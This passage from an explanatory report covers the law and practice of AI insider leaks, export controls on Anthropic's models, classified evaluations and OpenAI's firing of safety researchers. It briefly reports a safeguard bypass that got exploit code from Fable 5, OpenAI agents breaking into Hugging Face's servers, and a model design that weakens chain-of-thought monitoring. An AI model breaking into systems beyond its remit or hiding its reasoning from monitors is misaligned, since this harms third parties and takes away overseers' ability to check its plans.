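Prosecutors may also bring wire fraud charges, which carry up to 20 years in prison. In *Carpenter v. United States* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld the fraud convictions of a *Wall Street Journal* columnist who had told stockbrokers in advance what his columns would say. The Court reasoned that confidential business information was the newspaper's property, and that he had pretended to protect it while using it for a private scheme. The same reasoning could cover an employee who secretly copies weights to sell them. It fits less well when someone posts weights and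 openly admits it, though prosecutors could still argue that the employee deceived the company by pretending to be loyal until the upload.

### The hidden recorder at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, the OpenAI engineer whom the FBI arrested in October 2026, is charged under federal wiretap law, which avoids most of these difficulties. The law forbids intentionally using a device to record a private conversation without the consent of at least one participant. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the conversation contained a trade secret, that OpenAI guarded it well or that anybody else stood to gain. The maximum sentence is five years.

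According to the complaint, OpenAI staff found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room on September 30. Surveillance cameras allegedly showed Alfozan, who had no permission to enter the room, checking behind the television on October 5. Security staff found a second device in his unattended bag that day. National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* reports that a chatbot account associated with his wife allegedly contained questions about building and concealing recording equipment. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty.

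Officials presented the case as a national security matter from the start. In *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*, Metz and Mekelburg reported that Alfozan had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia and a member of the Saudi royal family had been trying to recruit him for an AI project there. The Saudi consulate offered to pay his bond. His lawyers replied that he was about to start parental leave and had travelled to Saudi Arabia and back 20 times in five years. These facts bear on whether he might flee, but they don't show that anyone received a recording.

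In November prosecutors told the court they knew of no evidence of spying, trade secret theft or work for a foreign government. Judge Alex Tse, who had earlier kept Alfozan in jail, then agreed to release him on a $1 million bond, saying that "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now". At the same hearing a prosecutor said investigators had found 540 recordings on one device, including dozens of meetings at OpenAI, and trade secret material on Alfozan's computer, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*.

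Trade secret material on an engineer's computer may have an innocent explanation. The Free Press Journal's *Who Is Abdulrahman Alfozan?* reports that OpenAI has said it has no indication that Alfozan improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data. Prosecutors could still add charges before the trial. The court has set it for January 20, 2027, but the defence plans to ask for a delay.

Wiretap law is little use against most insider leaks, because people normally leak what they have legitimately heard or read. An employee who secretly records a meeting they are attending generally commits no federal wiretap offence unless they do so to commit another crime or a civil wrong. California law is stricter and requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to the recording.

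### Suing instead: xAI and Xuechen Li

Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the owner of a trade secret can sue in federal court without waiting for prosecutors, and it has to show only that its case is more likely right than wrong. An employee who discloses a secret in breach of a duty to keep it is liable whatever the motive, although the Act gives immunity for certain confidential reports to officials. An employee who posts weights on principle might escape section 1832 but would almost certainly lose a civil case.

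In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had accepted a job at its competitor OpenAI. The complaint alleged that Li had sold about $7 million of xAI shares, copied confidential files from his work laptop to a personal system, and renamed files and deleted logs to hide the copying. xAI said that he admitted taking material when confronted, and that it later found more he had not mentioned.

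Within a week, Judge Rita Lin issued a temporary order that required Li to hand over devices and accounts for inspection and barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. Criminal cases rarely move that fast. In Ding's case, more than two years passed between his last download and the jury's verdict. Speed matters when a former employee may be about to use the files or pass them on. In extraordinary cases, the Act allows a court to order the seizure of a device without warning its owner.

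But a court cannot use the Act to keep an engineer from taking a job merely because of what they know. It needs evidence that they are likely to misuse a secret. This rule protects people who change employers, as AI researchers often do, but it leaves companies with little recourse when a former employee remembers a training method and nobody can show that they are using it.

Holding the new employer liable is harder still. xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that OpenAI had hired several xAI employees to obtain secrets. In February 2026 Judge Lin dismissed the complaint because it described what the employees had done without adequately alleging misconduct by OpenAI itself, and hiring them was not enough to make OpenAI liable. The judge allowed xAI to file a new version.

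Money is a poor remedy for leaked weights. A court can award the company's losses or the leaker's gains, plus up to twice that amount if the misconduct was wilful and malicious. But an engineer with a few million dollars in shares could not pay for a model that cost hundreds of millions to develop. An injunction would bind an engineer who had uploaded the weights, but it would not delete the copies. People who downloaded the weights later could also argue, as Andrew Bunner did in DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner, that the information was no longer secret.

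## Can a government make privately owned technology secret?

How well trade secret law protects a company's technology depends on how well the company guards it. A government might want stronger protection for a model it considers dangerous, but American officials generally can't classify something a private developer built with its own money. Congress has made exceptions for nuclear information and some patent applications. For model weights, the nearest tool is export control, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic for 18 days in June 2026. South Korea, Taiwan and Britain heavily penalize people who take private technology abroad or give it to a foreign power.

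### Why officials can't simply classify a company's model

Executive Order 13526, which governs classification, lets officials classify information only if the US government owns it, controls it, produced it or had it produced. Officials therefore can't classify Anthropic's model weights solely because a leak could be dangerous. The order's penalties for disclosure cover government staff, contractors, licensees and grantees, so they don't apply to employees of a company that has no such tie to the government.

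Officials may still classify technology that a private developer produces for the government, such as a model that an agency pays the developer to adapt for intelligence work. A contractor who creates information that seems to need classification must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

"Control" is vaguer, because the order doesn't define it. A sensible reading is that the government controls information when it has the right to decide who else may see it, not whenever it holds a copy. Suppose a company lends the National Security Agency (NSA) a copy of its weights for testing. If holding that copy counted as control, the loan would turn the company's own copy into a state secret, which would be odd, and companies would soon stop lending.

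A president could rewrite the order to remove the limit. That alone would have little effect on a private employee, because an executive order mainly directs officials and people who have accepted secrecy rules, and only a statute can create a crime. Prosecutors using the Espionage Act would also struggle to show that the government closely held a file that only a company possessed.

### Nuclear information and secret patents

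The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 applies to information regardless of who owns it. It defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or on the use of that material to produce energy. Data leaves the category only when the government releases it. A physicist who privately works out a new weapon design has therefore created Restricted Data before any official knows about it. This is why the government could sue *The Progressive* over an article by a writer who had never held a clearance.

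In 2001 the Department of Energy declared under the Atomic Energy Act that parts of a laser process for enriching uranium were Restricted Data, although a private Australian company, Silex Systems, had developed it. The Act also forbids patents on inventions useful only in atomic weapons, and lets inventors claim compensation. Someone who discloses Restricted Data can receive up to ten years in prison if they had reason to believe the data would be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. If they intended either, the maximum is life.

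A model's answers might be nuclear data, although its weights are not. If a model correctly put together unpublished details of a bomb design, the transcript would be Restricted Data on a literal reading of the Atomic Energy Act, even though nobody with a security clearance wrote it. Most developers' staff couldn't tell whether this had happened, because checking the answer requires access to the secrets. It would be much harder to argue that the weights themselves are Restricted Data because someone could extract a design from them.

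The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 reaches a wider range of subjects, but only after someone applies for a patent. It works as follows:

1. The Patent Office shows applications on sensitive subjects to defence and security agencies.
2. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the Patent Office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent.
3. The order lasts up to a year, and the office can renew it for as long as the agency says the national interest requires it.
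4. The inventor can seek compensation for the losses the order causes.

Someone who knows about a secrecy order and wilfully discloses the invention faces up to two years in prison. Patent Office figures show about 5,100 orders in force in 2010 and around 6,000 in the early 2020s. Most are renewals, and the office typically issues only about a hundred new orders a year. Many cover government-funded work, but some bind private inventors who had no connection to the government.

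An AI developer can avoid the Act by not filing a patent application. Weights are a poor subject for a patent, and a company that wants to keep a training method from its competitors has little reason to describe it in an application that the Patent Office would normally publish after 18 months. The Act therefore does nothing about the secrets that a company most wants to keep, though it is useful against an inventor who wants a patent and doesn't realise that the invention is sensitive.

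### The 2025 rule on weights

Export controls require a licence before someone sends a controlled item abroad, whoever owns it, but they don't make information secret in general. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the main system under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its rules cover physical goods, software and "technology", roughly the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item.

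The rules also apply inside the United States. If a company gives controlled technology or source code to an employee in the US who is a Chinese citizen without permanent residence, the law treats this as an export to China, called a "deemed export."

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which put model weights on the control list for the first time. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, notes that the rule used an adjustable threshold based on computing power. The threshold started at 10²⁶ operations, which only the largest training runs would reach. The rule excluded models whose weights the developer had published.

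Companies were due to start complying on May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. Sources disagree on whether the rule was ever rescinded. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, wrote that President Trump rescinded it immediately on retaking office, which can't be right given the May announcement. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes only a promise to rescind it. An analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, published on Mondaq, calls the current position a policy of non-enforcement. An employee who sent weights abroad might therefore have broken a rule that is still formally in effect, but a prosecutor would struggle to convince a jury that the employee should have obeyed it after the government had publicly abandoned it.

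### The letter of June 12, 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was sold to the general public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable's safeguards. They got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

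On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter. BIS uses such letters to tell one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for something other companies may do freely. It had mostly used them to block sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Anthropic needed a licence before exporting either model to any destination or releasing it to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried a Bloomberg report on the text. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

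The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the bypass could make the model work as a cyber weapon and Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic is an interested party, but it named the models, so others could check its claim.

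In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) identifies the policy choice behind this dispute. A government can control only models that add to what an adversary could already do, or it can control any model with a sensitive ability. Anthropic's defence works only under the first approach. Hoefer thinks the second is harder to dismiss than its critics admit, because nobody can take back an ability once it has spread. But the second approach could cover nearly every leading model, and it would achieve little where an equally capable model is already free to download.

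The restrictions ended in stages. On June 26 a second letter lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but left Fable 5 restricted (Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, 2026). On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Anthropic restored access to Fable the next day. The German broadcaster DW reported that the company had agreed to conditions, including that it proactively look for and deal with security problems.

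### Is using a model the same as receiving it?

Lawyers mostly objected that the letter treated access to a model as an export of the model. Someone who types a question into Fable receives an answer but never sees the weights, architecture or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that BIS said in 2016 that merely having potential access to technology doesn't count as a release. Three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, also treated remote use of software as outside the export rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access, which suggests that BIS didn't already have that power.

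The government's best reply is that a foreign laboratory could acquire some of a model's abilities without access to its weights, by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. This is called distillation, and Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese developers do it. But a similar problem already exists under the export rules for ordinary software. A skilled programmer can partly reconstruct a program's source code from its machine-readable version, yet giving that version to a foreigner in the United States isn't a deemed export. It is difficult to see why laborious reconstruction should matter for models when it doesn't for ordinary software.

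Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory, under which some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology. Working attack code could qualify if someone needs it to develop or use equipment already on the control list. This theory would justify blocking certain answers, but it is a weak basis for barring all foreigners from a model used mostly for ordinary tasks like writing emails and fixing spreadsheets.

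The legal grounds Lutnick cited also fit poorly. One concerns military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but the letter applied to Canadians and Danes. The other allows temporary controls on emerging technologies. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the statute requires for such controls. They also asked whether other models had the same ability and remained on sale.

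R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* adds a political objection. Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an order stating that it did not authorise mandatory government approval for new AI models. The letter imposed something very similar on one company, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court. This doesn't make the letter illegal, because the order did not take away Commerce's powers under other laws, but it makes it harder to believe that the government was applying a general policy.

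One customer, Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, sued on June 23 after its developers in Canada lost access to Fable. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports its claim that the department had exceeded its powers under the export statute. Congress has exempted export control decisions from the ordinary law on challenging federal agencies, so Legion faced a difficult case even if it was right about the rules. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on July 7 that the company had withdrawn its claims. No court decided whether the letter was lawful, and Commerce could send another.

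### What an employee who leaked weights would face

Most of these objections do not apply if an employee hands over the weights themselves, because whoever receives the file has the technology. Rozenshtein calls weights the cleanest fit for export control. A wilful violation of the Export Control Reform Act carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, compared with up to 15 years in prison for economic espionage.

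If an employee sold a model's weights to a foreign state while such a letter was in force, prosecutors would need to show that the weights required a licence, that the employee sent them abroad or released them to a foreign person without one, and that the employee knew this was unlawful. They wouldn't have to prove that the company guarded the file well, that it lost money, or that the employee meant to help a government, which is the point on which the espionage charges against Linwei Ding failed.

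The employee's best technical argument is that the letter was addressed to the company. An "is informed" letter imposes a duty on the person who receives it, and a junior engineer may never have seen it. But export law also punishes people who cause or help bring about a violation, and after June 12 everyone at Anthropic must have known that the government had restricted the models. The argument would be much stronger for an employee at a company that had kept its letter confidential, as companies usually do. Even without a letter, the employee could break the rules by knowingly supplying military-intelligence users in one of the listed countries.

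A letter like this also applies to people who aren't leaking in any ordinary sense. An engineer who shares weights with a French colleague on the same team has made a deemed export, even if the colleague needs them to fix the safeguard that worried the government. The second letter removed this problem for Mythos after two weeks.

An employee who posts weights online for everyone has a defence under the export regulations. Section 734.7 exempts unclassified technology and software once someone has made them available to the public without restricting their further distribution, and posting them on an open website is one way to do this. Read literally, the regulations would punish an employee who emails the weights to one person in Toronto but not one who posts them publicly.

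A court would probably look for a way around that result. Prosecutors could argue that only the owner can lift the restrictions on a file, so a thief can't "publish" it in the legal sense. They could also charge an earlier step, such as uploading the file to a server abroad before the public link went live. But the exemption doesn't mention the owner's permission. The government has also written exceptions to it for some encryption software and for computer files that make guns, which suggests that it knows how to keep published files under control when it wants to, but it has written none for weights. Until a court rules or BIS changes the text, the charge is least certain when the thief has published the file, which is also when the file is hardest to recover.

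People who download the posted weights and pass them on would have an even stronger claim to the exemption. This is largely sensible, because requiring a licence can't retrieve copies that are already in dozens of countries.

Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might have used section 734.7, since Fable was already widely available. That argument is hard to reconcile with the argument that users never received the model. But it creates a dilemma for Commerce, because if answering questions releases a model's technology, offering the service to hundreds of millions of people looks a lot like publishing it.

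An employee who disclosed an evaluation would be much safer under export law, because the June letter controlled the models, and a journalist who learns that Fable's safeguards failed has not received the model. That might change if the evaluation included working attack code, which could itself be controlled technology.

### When a test result becomes a state secret

Trump's order of June 2, 2026 linked AI development more directly to the classification system. Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other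 trusted partners. Officials may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

The administration finished its framework for testing AI models by early August but did not publish it. Neither the government nor the companies have to release results or say who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that in November the administration refused to give key documents to the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, despite an agreement they had reached after a lawsuit.

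The ownership limit still applies, so whether an evaluation result is secret depends on where it came from:

| Origin of the result | Can officials classify it? |
|---|---|
| The NSA tests the model | Yes, because the government produced it |
| The company runs secret test questions supplied by the NSA | Yes, to the extent that the result reveals the questions or other classified facts |
| The company tests the model under a government contract | Yes, if the contract makes the result something produced for the government |
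| The company runs its own tests at its own expense | No |
| The company gives officials a copy of its own result | Doubtful; it depends on what "control" means |
| Any test whose answers contain nuclear weapon designs | The answers may already be Restricted Data |

Two reports could therefore contain the same finding about the same model but have different legal status. If the NSA finds that a model can break into a power company's network, its report may be Top Secret, but if the model's developer independently finds the same thing, its report is an ordinary business document. An employee who gives the developer's report to a journalist breaks a contract and may face a trade secret claim, while one who hands over the NSA's report risks an Espionage Act charge.

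In practice, the government's information may be hard to separate from the company's own. A company's testers might read the government's assessment and base their own tests on it, and their questions could then reveal what officials were worried about. Any classified details the testers repeated in their own report would still be classified. A few facts could be sensitive even if no document is leaked. Because the threshold is secret, an employee who tells a reporter that one model fell just below it and another just above may have revealed roughly where it lies.

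Secrecy has a good justification here, because publishing a test of attack skills would make it less useful, and detailed results might show attackers which weaknesses a model can find. But the same rules can hide findings the public would want to know, such as that a popular model is dangerous. Outsiders cannot check whether officials classified a result merely to avoid embarrassment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and proposes that independent research centres with security clearances also assess the models. This would provide a check while keeping the tests secret.

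Officials who test a company's model could also leak it. The order calls for confidentiality and insider-risk protections when the government has access to a model. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' secrets without authority, but the maximum sentence is only one year.

It is still disputed how voluntary the arrangement is. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that it is voluntary in name only. A company that saw what happened to Anthropic in June has an obvious reason to cooperate. As more testing moves into the government's process, officials will be able to classify more of what is known about dangerous models.

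### South Korea, Taiwan and Britain

Some other democracies protect private technology without treating it as a government document. South Korea's Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology, in force since 2007, lets a minister designate "national core technologies". The list has mostly covered industries such as memory chips, displays, batteries and shipbuilding. A company still owns its technology, but it needs government approval to export a listed technology developed with state research money, and must notify the government before exporting one it developed with its own money.

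In South Korea, leaking a core technology abroad carries at least three years in prison. Amendments in force since July 2025 raised the maximum fine to 6.5 billion won, more than $4 million. Prosecutors now have to prove only that the leaker knew the technology would be used abroad, whereas before they had to prove that this was the leaker's purpose. In February 2025, under the older rules, a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years for leaking memory chip technology to the Chinese company CXMT.

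The Korean law also shows how protection of technology can extend to information about risks. Families of sick workers at Samsung's chip plants had sought safety reports listing the chemicals used there, and the company argued that the reports contained core technology. In 2019 the legislature restricted the release of information about core technologies. It also banned people from using lawfully obtained material containing industrial technology for any purpose other than the one for which they received it. Campaigners said this would stop workers from discussing what had made them ill. A list of chemicals that explains a worker's cancer can also help a competitor, and an AI incident report that reveals a danger can also reveal a weakness.

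Taiwan amended its National Security Act in 2022 to create separate offences for "national core key technologies". The government's list of these technologies includes advanced chip manufacturing. Someone who steals trade secrets in this category for a foreign power, or for China, faces 5 to 12 years in prison. Someone who takes them for use outside Taiwan, with no government involved, faces 3 to 10 years.

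Prosecutors used the law in August 2025 in a case about secrets from TSMC, the world's leading maker of advanced chips. They accused Chen Li-ming, who had left TSMC for the Japanese equipment maker Tokyo Electron, of persuading TSMC employees to give him details of its newest process, 2-nanometre. The alleged aim was to help Tokyo Electron improve its machines and win more business from TSMC. Prosecutors sought prison terms of 14 years for Chen and nine and seven years for two TSMC engineers. In December they also charged Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary, accusing it of failing to prevent the theft. The company said it had found no evidence that it had told staff to obtain the information.

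The recipient in the TSMC case was one of TSMC's suppliers, from a friendly country, and nobody was accused of helping a hostile state. In the United States, the comparable charge would be ordinary theft of trade secrets, which carries a maximum sentence of ten years.

Section 2 of Britain's National Security Act 2023 protects trade secrets without listing specific technologies. A person commits an offence if they obtain, copy, keep or disclose a trade secret without authority, know or have reason to know that they lack authority, and act for a foreign power or intend to benefit one. The maximum sentence is 14 years in prison. Prosecutors don't have to prove a prejudicial purpose, as they do under section 1.

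The British definition of a trade secret is also easier to meet than the American one. The information must be valuable because it isn't generally known, and it must be the kind of thing one would expect a company to protect, whether or not it did. So a developer with careless security could still rely on section 2.

| Law | Technology covered | Required foreign link | Prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
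| US Economic Espionage Act, section 1831 | Any trade secret | Intent or knowledge that the offence will benefit a foreign government or its agent | Up to 15 years |
| US export controls | Items that need a licence | Export, or release to a foreign person | Up to 20 years |
| South Korea | Listed core technologies | Knowledge that someone will use it abroad | At least 3 years |
| Taiwan | Trade secrets in listed core technologies | Use outside Taiwan, or theft for a foreign power | 3 to 10 years, or 5 to 12 |
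| UK National Security Act, section 2 | Any trade secret | Acting for a foreign power or intending to benefit one | Up to 14 years |

All of these laws could cover an employee who sells AI model weights to a foreign state, provided that South Korea and Taiwan had put the technology on their lists. They differ much more in how they would treat an employee who publishes weights on principle. Britain's section 2 would probably not apply, because that employee neither works for a foreign power nor wants to help one. South Korea's knowledge test would fit this case far better, since anyone who posts a leading model online knows that people abroad will use it.

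A list gives employees clear warning of what the state considers important, but officials have to keep it current in a field where a leading model can look ordinary within a year. Britain's definition doesn't go out of date, but it leaves a court to decide afterwards whether the information qualified. An American "is informed" letter is fast and identifies the product precisely, but the employees it affects may not know it exists.

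## How do AI companies prevent and punish leaks?

An AI developer can decide who opens a file, record what they do with it, and dismiss anyone it no longer trusts, but it can't prosecute its staff or revoke a security clearance. Restricting access does the most to protect model weights. Dismissal is the easiest penalty to use because the company doesn't have to prove that a leak took place. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information but did not say publicly what the information was.

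### Contracts, equity and monitoring

AI developers normally require new employees to sign a confidentiality agreement. It typically covers everything they learn at work that the company has not made public, and continues after they leave. Unlike officials classifying documents, companies don't have to set secrecy levels or end dates, so the same agreement covers model weights and a remark about next month's product launch. Almost anyone who talks about work has arguably broken such an agreement at some point, and managers choose which breaches to punish.

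Equity gives a company power over people who have already left. AI researchers often receive much of their pay as shares or similar rights, and in a private company they can usually sell these only when the company arranges a sale. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI required departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and to keep the promise secret, or risk losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, refused to sign the agreement, though he believed this would cost him about 85% of his family's wealth.

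OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them. That July Anthropic acknowledged that it too had signed non-disparagement agreements with some departing staff, and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

A promise not to criticise protects a company's reputation more than its technology, since it forbids even opinions based entirely on public facts. By contrast, in a June 2024 open letter reported in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind urged companies not to retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. Like Canada's public-interest defence, their proposal would send employees through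 internal channels first, but it would also cover dangers that involve no crime.

Companies can log what staff open and copy on work laptops, and read messages on work accounts. The case against Abdulrahman Alfozan, for example, included what he allegedly looked up with an internal AI tool. Private employers have less freedom than government agencies to investigate beyond work devices and accounts. A 1988 federal law bars most of them from using polygraphs, except when they are investigating a specific loss such as a theft and reasonably suspect the employee. California generally forbids employers to ask for access to personal accounts and messages, but makes an exception for material they reasonably believe is relevant to a misconduct investigation.

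### Limiting who can reach the weights

The best-known advice on protecting weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND. It identifies 38 ways to steal weights, including bribing or blackmailing an employee and getting a spy hired. It also describes five levels of security, from one that should stop amateurs to one that should withstand most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

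Several of its recommendations would make theft by an insider harder:

- Keep all copies of the weights on a small number of systems that the company controls and monitors.
- Reduce the number of people who can reach those systems.
- Make it hard to extract weights through the tools that staff use to work with a model.
- Set up an insider-threat programme, as US agencies with classified networks must.
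- Have outside experts attack the defences to test them.

Limiting who can copy a model's weights works because most researchers need to run the model, but very few need the weights themselves. A company can let hundreds of people use a model through an internal service that returns answers without giving them access to the weights.

Anthropic announced controls to prevent the theft of its model weights in May 2025. The company began to require two people to authorise access to the weights, and it limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold them. This limit makes a very large file slow to copy, which gives security staff a chance to notice. But Anthropic's policy at the time openly excluded sophisticated insiders, the people best placed to steal the weights, from the threats that these protections had to withstand.

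OpenAI says it keeps its most sensitive projects on separate systems with restricted access, and its shared code store does not contain model weights. It was responding to a Reuters investigation summarised in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026). Reuters' sources described much looser control over research documents, some of which staff could read on Slack. AI agents increase the risk because they can find the valuable files in a huge collection far faster than a person could. According to one source, OpenAI moved about a quarter of the engineers responsible for its production systems to security infrastructure in August 2026.

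Tighter limits on internal access slow work and also reduce safety, because a researcher who can't see another team's design may not learn that it has made a model harder to supervise.

### Vetting staff as governments do

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed much stricter controls in *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay on AI and national security. He thought foreign spies could easily steal the leading developers' secrets. He argued that staff would eventually need security clearances and intensive vetting, and would have to accept constant monitoring and less freedom to leave for another job. He doubted that companies could reach this standard without the government.

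Companies couldn't introduce security clearances on their own, because the government normally grants them only for its own work. A developer can check a candidate's background and references, but American law generally forbids rejecting someone because of their national origin. The law makes an exception for jobs with national security requirements imposed by a statute or presidential order.

Requiring clearances would change who can work on advanced AI, because non-citizens are generally ineligible. The export letter of June 2026 showed how much trouble a developer has when the government restricts its foreign staff. The benefit is also uncertain, since Chelsea Manning, Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira all held clearances. Vetting is more likely to catch an applicant whom a foreign state has already recruited than an employee who later loses faith in the company. Courts rarely review decisions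 to revoke clearances, so a researcher who criticised the government or the company could lose their career with little chance to contest it.

### OpenAI's dismissals in 2024

In April 2024, before Aschenbrenner published the essay, The Information reported that OpenAI had dismissed him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information.

Aschenbrenner gave his version on a podcast that June. After a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023, he wrote a memo warning that the company was doing too little to keep out foreign spies, and he shared it with members of the board. He said OpenAI later told him the memo was why it was firing him instead of just warning him. The alleged leak was of a different document, a set of ideas on preparing for advanced AI, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comments. He said he had removed sensitive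 details first, and that sharing safety ideas this way was normal at OpenAI.

OpenAI denied that Aschenbrenner's complaints about security had led to his departure, according to Portfolio's *Hiába takargatták, fény derült az OpenAI kényes titkára* (2024). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, thought Aschenbrenner's account looked bad for the company but warned that it was only one side. Much less is public about what Izmailov allegedly did.

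### The October 2026 dismissals

The three researchers OpenAI fired in 2026 were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All worked on AI safety, and much of their work concerned the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. People can read this text to check what a model is planning. Before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper that urged developers to preserve people's ability to do this.

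By the summer of 2026, there were fears that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning. Its new model, GPT-6 Astra, has a design called recurrent depth, in which information from a later layer of the network returns to an earlier one. This lets the model do more of its reasoning before it writes anything down. OpenAI's own documentation, quoted in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports "a substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor Astra's chain of thought. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, replied that Astra's reasoning between written steps was at most about twice as deep as that of GPT-4, a 2023 model. The design was also one of the company's most closely guarded secrets, so a conversation about this danger could easily touch on confidential information.

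Much of the dispute concerns their contacts with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. A Wall Street Journal investigation, republished by the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, gives the fullest account. Greenblatt had drafted a proposal for AI companies to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning, and in August Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar one. Balesni says that OpenAI authorised him to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

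Korbak dealt with Greenblatt for a different reason. In July hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, and OpenAI agreed to let METR investigate. Mia Glaese, the vice president responsible for safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would see too little. OpenAI gave METR limited access and assigned Korbak to work with it. METR then hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help analyse the agents' logs. Korbak says he communicated with Greenblatt through OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

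On September 1, The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks, OpenAI opened a leak inquiry. Its security staff called in several employees, including the three researchers, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. In some of those chats, the researchers had turned on disappearing messages, which the app deletes after a set time. A week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at the same hour and fired them.

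They say they heard different reasons:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him that it was because of how he had communicated with METR. He also told the Journal that OpenAI had accused him of using "unsanctioned channels". According to his post in Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), nobody told him what he had said or when, and OpenAI put nothing in writing.
- Balesni says he heard that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that OpenAI thought he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies.
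- Wang says the only reason she heard was that she had accessed an executive's email. OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and she says she had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she says, she told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI says all three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. In an October 9 statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company referred to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox itself,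 but did not explain what the problem was.

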